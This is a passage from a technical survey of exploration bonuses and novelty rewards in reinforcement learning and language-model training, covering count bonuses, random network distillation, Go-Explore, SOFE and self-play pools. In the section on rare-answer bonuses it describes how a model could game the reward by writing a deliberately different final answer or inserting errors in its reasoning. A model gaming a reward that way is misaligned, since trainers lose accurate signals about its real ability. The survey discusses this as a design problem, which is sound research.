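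The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. It favours parents that perform well and have produced few offspring, which spreads effort across the archive. Over one run, its agents improved from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. A version that always modified the latest agent did worse. As in the maze, an individual that looks mediocre may lead to a better one.

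In both systems, the archive determines the language model's input, and the model's weights stay fixed. *ExTra*, the 2026 method that stores past responses for each prompt, instead puts the comparison with those responses into the reward, so training changes the weights.

A system can also use its archive to filter out repetitive candidates before testing them. ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin introduced in 2025, compares an embedding of each new program with those of stored programs. If the closest match is too similar, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system discards the new program if it isn't.

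This filter compares programs' code, whereas novelty search compares their behaviour. Two programs can look unrelated and compute the same thing, and changing one character can completely alter what a program does. Comparing behaviour would avoid both errors, but it requires running the program, which the filter is meant to avoid. Behaviour is even harder to compare for research ideas, because testing one can take a whole experiment. The 2026 trial that penalised ideas for sharing words with earlier ones used an even cruder measure, which may partly explain its modest results.

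## Whole history, current episode or current batch

Novelty search stores past behaviours and measures distances to them. Reinforcement learning more often keeps a count. An agent, meaning a policy that acts step by step in an environment, gets an exploration bonus for reaching a state that it has seldom visited:

$$r_t = e_t + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the reward from the task, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus on the fourth visit is half the bonus on the first, and by the hundredth it is a tenth. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ because the error in an average of $N$ noisy measurements does too. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent has the least information about the reward.

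The count can run over the whole of training, restart with each episode (one run through the environment), or cover only the current batch. The same state can be familiar under one count and new under another.

### Learned substitutes for a count

Counting states doesn't work when they almost never repeat, as with video game screens. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the count with a neural network's prediction error, a method that BR-NS later used for novelty search. The network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network on the screens the agent sees, and its squared error is the bonus.

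The reference set is therefore everything the agent has seen in training, as far as the predictor retains it. To check that the error reflects a count of similar past inputs, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

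Earlier bonuses rewarded an agent for failing to predict the next screen. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because no amount of experience makes static predictable. If the agent instead predicts the output of a fixed random network, the target depends only on the current screen, so the agent can in principle learn it.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent trained on the bonus alone, without the game's score, consistently found more than half. That agent explored more when its training also counted the bonuses it could earn after a "game over". The predictor keeps learning across games either way, so this setting changes how far ahead the agent looks but not which past it compares with.

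*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out two weaknesses of the bonus: it disappears over time as the predictor learns to generalise, and it depends on how the random network is initialised. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

Another substitute estimates the count itself. On each visit to a state, the trainer flips a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the result from the state. Coin flips are unpredictable, so the network's best prediction is the average of the flips for that state. After $n$ visits, the square of that average has an expected value of $1/n$, the inverse of the count. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models, with 20 coins per visit to reduce the noise.

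### One map or endless maps

These bonuses all compare the current state with those seen over the whole of training. That suits Montezuma's Revenge, where every game has the same rooms. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) tested what happens when the environment changes between episodes.

In the paper's MultiRoom task, an agent must cross a series of rooms with lava walls. Touching a wall ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a reward, so random moves almost never succeed. The whole-history bonus was $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counted all visits to the agent's current coordinates. The current-episode bonus was 1 the first time the agent reached those coordinates in an episode and 0 after that. Each episode used a map drawn at random from a set of varying size. The table gives the average reward over five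 training runs.

| Number of maps | Whole-history bonus | Current-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Endless | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A high count on a single map means that the agent has already explored that spot, but with endless maps it means only that the agent has stood at the same coordinates in other mazes. After 10,000 such visits, the whole-history bonus has fallen to 0.01, even if those coordinates now hold the door to the next room. The current-episode bonus resets in each maze. The pattern was the same in a version with monsters, where moving from one map to endless maps cut the whole-history score from 0.99 to 0.00 and left the current-episode score at about 0.75.

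The order reverses on Corridors, a task with one fixed map, where the whole-history bonus scored 0.96 and the current-episode bonus 0.10. Suppose an episode is just long enough to walk down one of $M$ corridors, and only one leads to the exit. Every corridor offers the same number of first visits, so a current-episode bonus gives the agent no reason to try a different one next time, and its chance of settling on the right one is $1/M$. A whole-history bonus shrinks in the corridor the agent keeps using, which makes the others more attractive. The current-episode score of 0.10 is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.68, so that bonus must have worked in some of them.

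### What the episodes have in common

Henaff and colleagues explain both results by how much structure the episodes share. Let $\psi(s)$ be the feature of a state that the bonus counts, such as its coordinates. For each map $c$, they define the value of a feature $z$ as the lowest value, under the best possible policy, of any reachable state with that feature:

$$V^\star_{\psi,c}(z)=\inf_{s:\,\psi(s)=z} V^\star(s).$$

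A whole-history bonus works if this function is much the same on every map, because the bonus eventually leads the agent to features that are valuable everywhere. If the function changes from map to map, the agent may use up the bonus for a feature before reaching the map where that feature matters.

The choice of feature can therefore matter as much as the choice of maps. Henaff and colleagues reran MultiRoom with endless maps but counted the game's text messages instead of coordinates. A message that a door has opened signals progress on any map. The whole-history bonus's score rose from 0.00 to 0.99, and the current-episode bonus's score fell from 0.87 to 0.59. In KeyRoom, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, neither bonus solved the task with coordinates. With messages, the whole-history bonus scored 0.97 and the current-episode bonus scored 0.89.

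The average cosine similarity between the value functions of two randomly drawn maps measures shared structure. In MultiRoom with endless maps, it was 0.198 for coordinates and 0.951 for messages, as the explanation predicts.

They also found that as the number of maps rose from 3 to 5 to 10, the similarity for coordinates fell from 0.465 to 0.358 to 0.278, and the whole-history score fell too. This comparison adds little evidence, because the similarity figures follow from the number of maps. Two draws from three maps pick the same map a third of the time, so a similarity of 1 for the same map and 0.198 for different maps gives $\tfrac13+\tfrac23(0.198)=0.465$. The switch from coordinates to messages is better evidence, since the maps stayed the same. The explanation is harder to use for choosing a bonus in advance, because calculating the value function exactly requires a solution to the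 task.

### Multiplying the two bonuses

A trainer who can't tell how much the episodes have in common can multiply the whole-history bonus by the current-episode bonus. The agent then earns a bonus only for its first visit to a spot in each episode, and the bonus is smaller if it has often visited that spot before. The product scored 0.83 on MultiRoom with endless maps and coordinates, 0.91 on Corridors, 0.99 on KeyRoom and 0.97 on MultiRoom with messages. In Corridors, every corridor offers the same number of first visits, so the whole-history part determines which corridor has the larger bonus. In MultiRoom, the whole-history part probably shrinks at about the same rate everywhere, so the product is roughly a scaled-down current-episode bonus.

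For environments without convenient features to count, Henaff and colleagues used a current-episode bonus called E3B. It describes each state by a learned vector $\phi(s)$ and compares it with the earlier states of the episode:

$$b(s_t)=\phi(s_t)^\top\Big[\sum_{i<t}\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top+\lambda I\Big]^{-1}\phi(s_t).$$

If the vector labels each state with a single 1 among zeros, the bonus equals $1/(n+\lambda)$ after $n$ earlier visits in the episode. With $\lambda=0.1$, the bonus is 10 on the first visit and about 0.91 on the second.

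Across 16 tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small game environments, multiplying E3B by the random-network bonus clearly beat E3B alone, while adding the two gave no meaningful improvement. The whole-history bonus shrinks throughout training, but the current-episode bonus resets every episode and so soon dominates a sum. In a product, the whole-history bonus still affects which states get a larger reward, however small it becomes.

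Multiplying a whole-history bonus by E3B is a safe choice but not always the best. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic houses that differ between episodes, the product performed better than whole-history bonuses but worse than E3B alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, it performed almost as well as the random-network bonus, while E3B alone did poorly.

### Rare answers to mathematics questions

In language-model training, prompts correspond to the maps in MultiRoom, where visits on one map used up the bonus on another. Song and colleagues avoid this problem in their whole-history bonus by keeping a separate count $N(x,a)$ for each question $x$ and answer $a$. The answer "12" can then earn a bonus on a question where it is new, even if the model has often given it as a wrong answer to another question.

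The current episode has no exact counterpart in language model training, because a rollout produces only one final answer. The closest equivalent is the group of rollouts for the same prompt, but credit works differently. A game-playing agent that uses up a bonus early in an episode lowers its own later rewards, and the update accounts for this. If one rollout repeats another's answer, however, it lowers the other rollout's reward as well as its own.

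Song and colleagues compared four exploration signals for the answer $a_i$ in a group of $n$ rollouts, where $b_i=\min\{1,\sqrt{1/N(x,a_i)}\}$.

| Signal | Formula |
|---|---|
| History | $b_i$ |
| History, mean baseline | $b_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} b_j$ |
| History, constant baseline | $b_i-b_0$ |
| Batch | $-\frac1n\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1[a_i=a_j]$ |

They multiply the signal by 0.1 or 0.2 and add it to the GRPO advantage, so GRPO's own normalisation doesn't cancel any of it.

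Counting answers instead of whole solutions keeps the number of things to explore small. However, Song and colleagues prove that even when many solutions lead to few answers, a learner may in the worst case have to try a number of solutions proportional to the total number of solutions. The amount of exploration needed depends on the number of answers only if learning about one solution also gives the model information about others with the same answer.

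A model could also easily exploit a bonus for rare answers by reasoning to 12 as usual and then writing 13. To prevent this, Song and colleagues mask the final answer during the update. If $y$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the final answer, the gradient passes through $\pi(y\mid x)$ but not through $\pi(a\mid y,x)$. Training can then reinforce reasoning that leads to a rare answer, but not writing a different number at the end. The mask doesn't prevent a deliberate error earlier in the reasoning, which would still earn the bonus.

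### Accuracy and variety after training

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with eight rollouts per question. The easier training set had 7,500 questions from MATH, and the harder one had 3,840 from DAPO. The table shows pass@1 and pass@32 at the end of training, averaged over four test sets and three runs.

| Signal | Llama, easier | Llama, harder | Qwen, easier | Qwen, harder |
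|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| History | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| History, mean baseline | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| History, constant baseline | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The constant baseline gave the best pass@1 in three of the four settings, and the batch penalty gave the best pass@32 in three. Many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

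The plain history bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results, and it lowered Qwen's pass@1. Song and colleagues suspect that it makes the models return to wrong answers too often. The usual bonus is designed for noisy rewards, which take repeated visits to estimate, but a mathematics checker is exact, so one visit is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

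The benefit of subtracting a constant is harder to explain, since a true constant has no effect on the average update. Part of the reason may be an exception that Song and colleagues made. In both versions with a baseline, they set the signal to zero when all eight answers are right, because it would otherwise penalise correct answers that the model has often given. This exempts only right answers from the subtraction, which in effect adds a small reward for being right on questions that the model has nearly mastered.

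The batch penalty's advantage in pass@32 comes mostly from a smaller decline late in training. At each method's best checkpoint, average pass@32 was 55.0% for GRPO and 54.9% for the batch penalty. By the end of training, it had fallen to 48.3% for GRPO and 51.0% for the batch penalty. Stopping GRPO at its best checkpoint would therefore have preserved at least as much pass@32 as adding the penalty did.

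Song and colleagues also counted the distinct answers in a batch of eight.

| Signal | Solved questions | Unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| History, constant baseline | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Batch | 2.28 | 5.39 |

Only the batch penalty made a clear difference, and it did so only on unsolved questions. When all eight answers are wrong, every GRPO advantage is zero, so the penalty is the only signal. When four of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1, and the penalty for matching the other three is at most $0.2\times\tfrac38=0.075$.

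### Opposite ways to satisfy the bonus

A history bonus and a batch penalty can each reach their best value without useful exploration. Suppose a model hasn't solved a question and the trainer updates the history counts only between batches.

| Batch of eight answers | History bonus for each | Batch penalty for each |
|---|---|---|
| Eight copies of an answer with a count of 1 | 1 | −0.875 |
| Eight different answers, each with a count of 100 | 0.1 | 0 |

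Eight identical answers all earn the history bonus as long as that answer has been rare in training so far. The bonus can therefore produce a model that explores over time but repeats itself when a user samples it several times. The batch penalty has the opposite flaw, since a model can avoid it forever by giving the same set of eight distinct answers at every step.

Song and colleagues present these as extreme cases, and in their experiments the two signals partly helped each other. The results still leaned in the expected directions. Models trained with the history bonus and a constant baseline solved more training questions and found more distinct answers over the course of training. The batch penalty gave more variety at any one time.

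A reward that compares outputs only within the current batch can miss repetition across batches. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in R-Zero, an earlier system in which one model writes questions and another learns to solve them. R-Zero penalises questions for resembling others in the same batch. The penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety, but the share of new questions that duplicated one from an earlier round rose from 71% to 84%, according to a language-model judge. The solver's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

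R-Diverse stores past questions and also penalises a new one for its similarity to the closest stored question and for its average similarity to all of them. The share of new questions that were duplicates fell only from 59% to 53%, but the score kept rising and reached 52.6 after five rounds. The method also measures similarity differently, by comparing programs that solve the questions, and retrains the solver on old questions. Removing only the two memory penalties lowered the score to 49.9, so the longer memory accounts for a good part of the gain.

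### Combining history with the current group

ExTra, from Hu and colleagues, rewards correct solutions for differing from those in a reference set. For each problem, this set combines the six most recent correct solutions in memory with the current group, so a solution must differ from both to get a large reward.

This bonus alone raised average pass@1 by 4.0 points over GRPO, in addition to the pass@16 gain described earlier. In the full method, which also restarts failed attempts from promising intermediate steps, average pass@16 rose from 65.2% without the bonus to 73.2% at the default weight, but fell to 60.9% at five times that weight. Hu and colleagues didn't test the memory and the groupmates separately, so the results don't show which scope produced the gains.

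Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, combines the scopes in a different order. It first uses the coin-flip network to estimate how familiar each solution is, based on the whole of training. It then standardises the resulting bonuses within the group and sets negative values to zero. A solution can therefore earn a bonus if it is less familiar than the others in its group, even if the model has produced many like it, much as "Lisbon" did in the earlier city example.

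MERCI also limits how much the bonus can change the original advantage $A_i$. For a right answer, the new advantage is at most $(1+\alpha)A_i$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For a wrong answer, the bonus cannot turn the penalty into a reward. When every rollout in the group fails, $A_i$ is zero and so is the limit. The method therefore adds no exploration on those questions, where Song and colleagues' signals have the most influence.

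Compared with GRPO, MERCI raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@k on mathematics from 65.8% to 67.4%, and its average accuracy per attempt from 40.5% to 42.2%. On Spider, a set of database queries unlike those in training, it raised pass@16 from 82.9% to 85.6%. The untrained model scored 94.6% on Spider, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the drop under GRPO.

Other work copies the game-playing methods more directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* lists one method that applies random network distillation to language models and another that measures novelty from a model's internal activations.

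A batch bonus may add little when the model already explores widely. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which document-search agents earned an extra 0.1 if no other run in the batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. Training with the task reward alone expanded the agents' capabilities more than training with the bonus did. The comparison is uneven because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. But the untrained model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, which left the bonus little room to increase variety.

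## What happens when the reference set changes during training

Archives and visit counts grow throughout training, and a group of rollouts changes whenever the policy does, so rewards based on them are nonstationary. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the same action in the same state keeps the same expected reward. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that the usual convergence guarantees depend on this assumption, which exploration bonuses break.

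### Two sources of change

A reference set can change because it accumulates past outputs. A count bonus of $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a state, can only fall as visits accumulate, and it falls more slowly each time. It drops by 0.29 between the first and second visits, but by only 0.0005 between the 100th and the 101st.

The set can also change because it consists of the policy's own current outputs. One example is state-entropy maximisation, which trains an agent to spread its visits evenly across states. The reward for reaching a state $s$ is $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the estimated share of the agent's visits that go to $s$. If an agent makes 90% of its visits to room A and 10% to room B, a visit to A earns 0.11 and a visit to B earns 2.30. If the shares swap, the rewards swap too. Unlike a count bonus, the reward for a state rises again when the agent visits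 that state less often, and it can change as quickly as the policy does.

### What outdated value estimates do

Many methods learn a value estimate, which predicts the total reward that will follow an action. Both kinds of change make these estimates wrong, in different ways.

An agent that estimates a count bonus by averaging all the bonuses it has received in a state will overestimate the next one. After 100 visits its estimate is 0.19, but the next bonus is only 0.10. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, explain that learning takes more data because the target keeps changing. They add that old bonuses persist in the estimate, so agents explore too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

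When the reference set is the agent's own current behaviour, its reward estimates can rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose the agent in the two rooms has just switched to B, and its estimates are still 2.30 for B and 0.11 for A. Each visit to B now pays 0.11. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, its estimate for B is still 0.87 after ten more visits. B therefore still ranks above A, although a visit to A would now earn 2.30. Such an agent can swing between the rooms without settling on an even split.

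Morere and Ramos learn one value function $Q$ for the task and another, $U$, for exploration, and choose actions by $Q+\kappa U$. Setting $\kappa$ to zero stops exploration immediately, because $Q$ contains no old bonuses. However, $U$ must still be learned from a bonus that changes during training.

GRPO keeps no value estimates and scores each group from scratch, so this problem doesn't arise in the same form. An outdated reward can still affect later training because it has already changed the policy.

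### Detachment and Go-Explore

An agent can also use up the bonuses along a path before it explores the area beyond. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls this *detachment*. Its example is a hypothetical agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent explores half of the west maze, then happens to enter the east maze and explores all of it. Large bonuses remain in the unexplored half of the west maze, but there are almost none left on the path to it, and the agent's network has probably forgotten how to get there.

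The forgetting matters as much as the used-up bonus. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, an unseen state 50 steps away with a reward of 1 is still worth 0.61 at the start. An agent with accurate estimates would go back for it. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that accurate estimates are hard to maintain for a distant area the agent no longer visits.

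One possible remedy is to let the bonus grow back. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes an early version, Sutton's 1990 Dyna-Q+ agent, whose bonus for a state grew with the time since the agent last visited it. Ecoffet and colleagues object that an agent could then repeat the same fruitless exploration indefinitely. Training on stored past experience could also help, but the store would have to be very large to keep data about the abandoned area, and large stores make training less stable.

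Their own remedy, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places that the agent has reached and the routes to them. It groups similar states into cells and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, usually favouring cells that the agent has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way, either by restoring a saved state of the simulator or by running a policy trained to reach it.
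3. Explore from there, for example with 100 random actions in an Atari game.
4. Add any new cells and the routes to them, and replace a stored route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

Familiarity affects where the agent starts exploring, not the reward it must learn to predict. Every cell keeps a nonzero chance of being selected, so the agent can always return to the abandoned half of the west maze.

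*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) reports that Go-Explore averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a previous best of 11,618, and 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods scored nothing under the same test conditions. These runs restored simulator states during exploration, then trained a policy to follow the best routes despite random disturbances. Another version returned to earlier states by running a policy and used cells based on hand-picked features such as the room number. It scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall.

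These scores show that remembering and returning works, but not that detachment caused the earlier failures. In a simulated task where a robot arm puts an object on a shelf, an agent with a count bonus over the same cells never earned a reward, even with 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore used for exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to a different problem, *derailment*, in which random exploratory actions interrupt the precise sequence needed to get back to a promising state. In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) ran one algorithm with and without exploration after the return, and found that this exploration helped agents reach more varied states. Their comparison isolates the value of exploring after the return, but it doesn't test detachment either.

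### SOFE: showing the agent what determines its bonus

Creus Castanyer and colleagues' method, SOFE (Stationary Objectives For Exploration), keeps the changing bonus but adds the statistics that determine it to the agent's input. For a count bonus, these are the counts for every state. For state-entropy maximisation, they are the mean and standard deviation of the states visited. For E3B, the current-episode bonus described earlier, the input includes the matrix that summarises the episode so far.

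Suppose an agent stands at a junction with a corridor on each side. Without the visit counts, the junction looks the same throughout training, even though the better direction keeps changing. Adding the counts to the agent's input lets it see that it has visited the left corridor 100 times and the right one never. This makes the bonus a fixed function of the input, so the single rule of going where the count is low remains correct.

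The team tested SOFE with a count bonus in a maze where the agent needed 75 coordinated actions to reach its only reward. Three learning algorithms came close to the best possible result, but only with SOFE. One of the three had a recurrent network, which could in principle have learned to keep its own count. In another test, the team gave trained agents a false record of having visited every place except one, and the agents headed for that place. This suggests that SOFE might also help with detachment, because an agent could still identify an abandoned frontier from the counts.

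SOFE also improved E3B. In Procgen-Maze, where every episode has a new layout and new graphics, E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE.

The results are weaker on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and must choose right at every step to reach the reward. On the largest grid, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a billion episodes. The table compares the average returns of SOFE and DeRL, an earlier method that trains separate policies for exploring and for performing the task. A return of 1 is nearly the maximum.

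| Method | Size 10 | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRL with DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| DeRL with A2C | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SOFE with A2C | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DeRL with PPO | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| SOFE with PPO | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

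SOFE has a clear advantage only with DQN on the three larger grids. With A2C, it does worse than DeRL on four of the five grid sizes.

Some of the improvement in the maze results might come from the map of visited places rather than from a steadier reward, because such a map is a useful memory for any explorer. The recurrent network makes this less likely, since it could learn to remember those places without the map, but it may not have done so.

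SOFE requires statistics that the trainer can update after every step and that are small enough to show to the agent. For random network distillation, those statistics would include all the weights of the predictor network. SOFE is also a poor fit for rewards that compare rollouts within a group. The model can't condition a rollout on others in the group that it hasn't finished writing, and if it could, the rollouts would no longer be independent samples.

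### A frozen archive in novelty search

A trainer can instead avoid the problem by freezing the reference set. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* describes a direct test of what novelty search loses when the set is frozen.

The team measured *evolvability*, the ability of individuals to produce varied offspring. They made 5,000 mutated copies of each individual and divided the space of outcomes into 2,500 cells. They then calculated what share of the cells the copies reached and how evenly the copies were spread over those cells. The tasks were the hard maze from the early novelty search experiments and a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball.

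They ran novelty search normally for a fixed number of generations, saved the archive and the population as a reference set, and replaced the population with random individuals. In one condition, the search then scored every new individual only against the saved set. In the control condition, the set kept changing as usual. Each condition had 20 runs per task.

Both measures of evolvability dropped sharply when the random individuals arrived. They recovered quickly in the control runs and stayed low in the frozen ones.

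Suppose possible behaviours run from 0 to 10, and the saved set contains every whole number except 7. If novelty is the average distance to the two nearest stored behaviours, 7 scores 1 and every other whole number scores 0.5. With a frozen set, 7 always scores highest, so the whole population can gather there. With a moving set, once two individuals occupy 7, a third would score 0 there and higher elsewhere. The search then keeps favouring individuals whose offspring land far away.

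However, the frozen condition both stopped the archive from growing and removed the current population from the reference set, so individuals no longer lowered one another's scores by crowding together. The experiment doesn't show which change made the results worse. A frozen archive might have worked much better if individuals had still been compared with the current population.

A changing reference set doesn't always produce evolvability either. The team cites studies of two-legged walking and of mazes with narrow corridors in which novelty search scored lower on evolvability than selection for performance. They suggest that when most mutations make a robot fall or crash, the search discards a working individual before it has left enough working offspring.

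### A frozen model in language-model training

Maniparambil and colleagues took the opposite approach. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on difficult mathematics. After the model had learned from worked puzzle solutions, they froze a copy of it and started reinforcement learning, with eight rollouts per puzzle.

The novelty bonus depends on how surprising a solution is to the frozen copy. If the copy gives a token $y_t$ the probability $p_t$, the token's surprise is $-\log p_t$. A solution's novelty $s$ is the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens, because an average over all 25,000 or so tokens hardly differs between solutions. For correct solutions only, the reward increases by

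$$0.1\times\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of novelty among the correct solutions in the group. The bonus therefore lies between −0.2 and +0.2.

| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Worked puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% |
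| Then reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced how often the model abandoned a line of reasoning and went back, from 0.41 to 0.08 times per solution. With the bonus, the figure returned to 0.41.

The improvement in pass@32 is uncertain. Out of 100 problems, the model trained with the bonus solved 16 that the model trained without it missed, and missed 9 that the other model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, the bonus raised pass@32 by 1.3 points on one and lowered it by 2 points on the other. The bonus also reduced accuracy on Bridges, one of the training puzzles, from 79.5% to 46.0%.

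Maniparambil and colleagues froze the reference because they expected a novelty measure based on the current policy to drift towards whatever the model already did well, but they did not test that version. In smaller pilot runs, they compared the frozen-reference bonus with several ways of adding randomness to the model's word choice. One of these matched the bonus at its peak but then deteriorated.

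A solution's novelty under the frozen copy never changes, but its bonus also depends on the other correct solutions in the group, so its reward can still change during training. A solution with a novelty of 5.2 gains reward if the only other correct solution has 5.0 and loses reward if the other has 5.4. As the model moves away from the frozen copy, the novelty needed for a positive bonus rises.

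### Whether different aims explain the disagreement

The novelty search experiment measured whether a population could regain the ability to produce varied behaviour after a random restart. In the language model experiment, the bonus was meant to protect useful behaviour the model already had when training began. A frozen copy of the starting model suits that aim because it still behaves as the model did before reinforcement learning. A search for new behaviour needs a reference set that is updated with what it has just found.

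The aims explain part of the disagreement, but the designs also differ. The evolutionary runs selected only for novelty, so freezing the set left the search only a few fixed gaps to pursue. In the language-model runs, a puzzle checker supplied most of the reward, and solutions still competed with others in their group. The evolutionary experiment lasted hundreds of generations, while the best mathematics result came after 15 training steps, before the frozen copy had much time to become outdated.

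The evolutionary study also provides stronger evidence, because it compared a frozen set with a moving one and found a large difference. The puzzle study compared a frozen reference only with no novelty bonus at all, so a moving reference could still do better. A longer language-model run with both kinds of reference would test this more directly.

### Opponents as a moving reference set

In a competitive game, the opponents are the reference set, since a strategy's reward depends on whom it plays. In *self-play*, a program trains against itself or its earlier versions, so the opponents change as it learns.

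Training only against the latest opponent can cause cycles like those that an inconsistent judge causes in win-rate training. In rock-paper-scissors, each new strategy beats its predecessor, but after three rounds the program returns to its original strategy.

A pool of past opponents makes this harder. Fictitious self-play, for instance, trains each new strategy against the average of its opponents' past strategies. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, trained in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier agents and included agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others.

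*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the pool's size in Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model rewrites programs, and an evolutionary search keeps those that do best against the champions of the last $K$ rounds. The new champion then joins the pool.

When the team instead evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs, the evolved programs together beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones. But each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, so what it learned against its own opponent generalized poorly to the others.

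In runs of the full method from 96 different starting programs, increasing $K$ from 1 to 10 reduced the number of cycles by 77%. A cycle is a set of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some reduction is expected, because every cycle requires an older champion to beat a newer one, and a larger pool selects against that.

A better test is how the champions did against 317 human programs they hadn't trained on. The share they beat or tied rose over the rounds for every value of $K$, even when only the latest champion counted. One of the best programs beat 80% of the human ones. So cycling slowed or complicated progress but didn't prevent it.

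The target also becomes steadier as the pool grows. When $K=1$, a new champion is the entire reference set, but with a full history it is only one of ten opponents after ten rounds. Champions from different starting programs came to behave more alike over time, although their code remained just as varied. A large pool of opponents rewards programs for doing well against all of them and does not reward variety itself.

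### Frozen, slowly updated, growing or sampled

| Reference set | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A fixed meaning for the score, and a comparison with the starting point | An answer still counts as novel after the policy has begun to repeat it |
| Slowly updated | A steady target between updates, and a focus on recent behaviour | Old behaviour becomes novel again, and cycles can return |
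| Growing | A record of everything tried | More storage and comparisons, and less influence for each new entry |
| Sampled from the history | Access to old behaviour at a fixed cost | Noisier rewards, and important entries that are often absent |

A frozen reference set works best when the policy should stay close to its starting range or when training is short. Otherwise, the trainer needs another comparison, such as one between outputs in the same group, to detect repetition.

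Updating the set slowly, for example by replacing the frozen copy every few hundred steps, limits how outdated it can become. The reward function then stays constant between updates and changes abruptly at each one. The right interval depends on how long a behaviour needs to stay familiar. In the spiral experiments, novelty search needed a long memory of past behaviours.

A growing reference set protects against returning to old behaviour, but common old patterns can crowd out newer ones. This probably happened when PEARL kept an unlimited history of failures.

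Sampling reduces the computation needed per round. If each round draws 10 opponents from a pool of 100, a particular opponent appears in 10% of rounds and has a 12% chance of being absent from any given 20 consecutive rounds. During such a gap, the policy can lose its defence against that opponent. Trainers can reduce this risk by sampling more often from the opponents that still beat the current policy, as AlphaStar's league did. For novelty search, random sampling may be enough, since Gomes and colleagues had the most success with archives filled at random.

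As with win rates, trainers need a separate fixed set to measure progress, whichever set supplies the reward. Kumar and colleagues used the 317 human programs for this.

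## How relative rewards are gamed and what limits it

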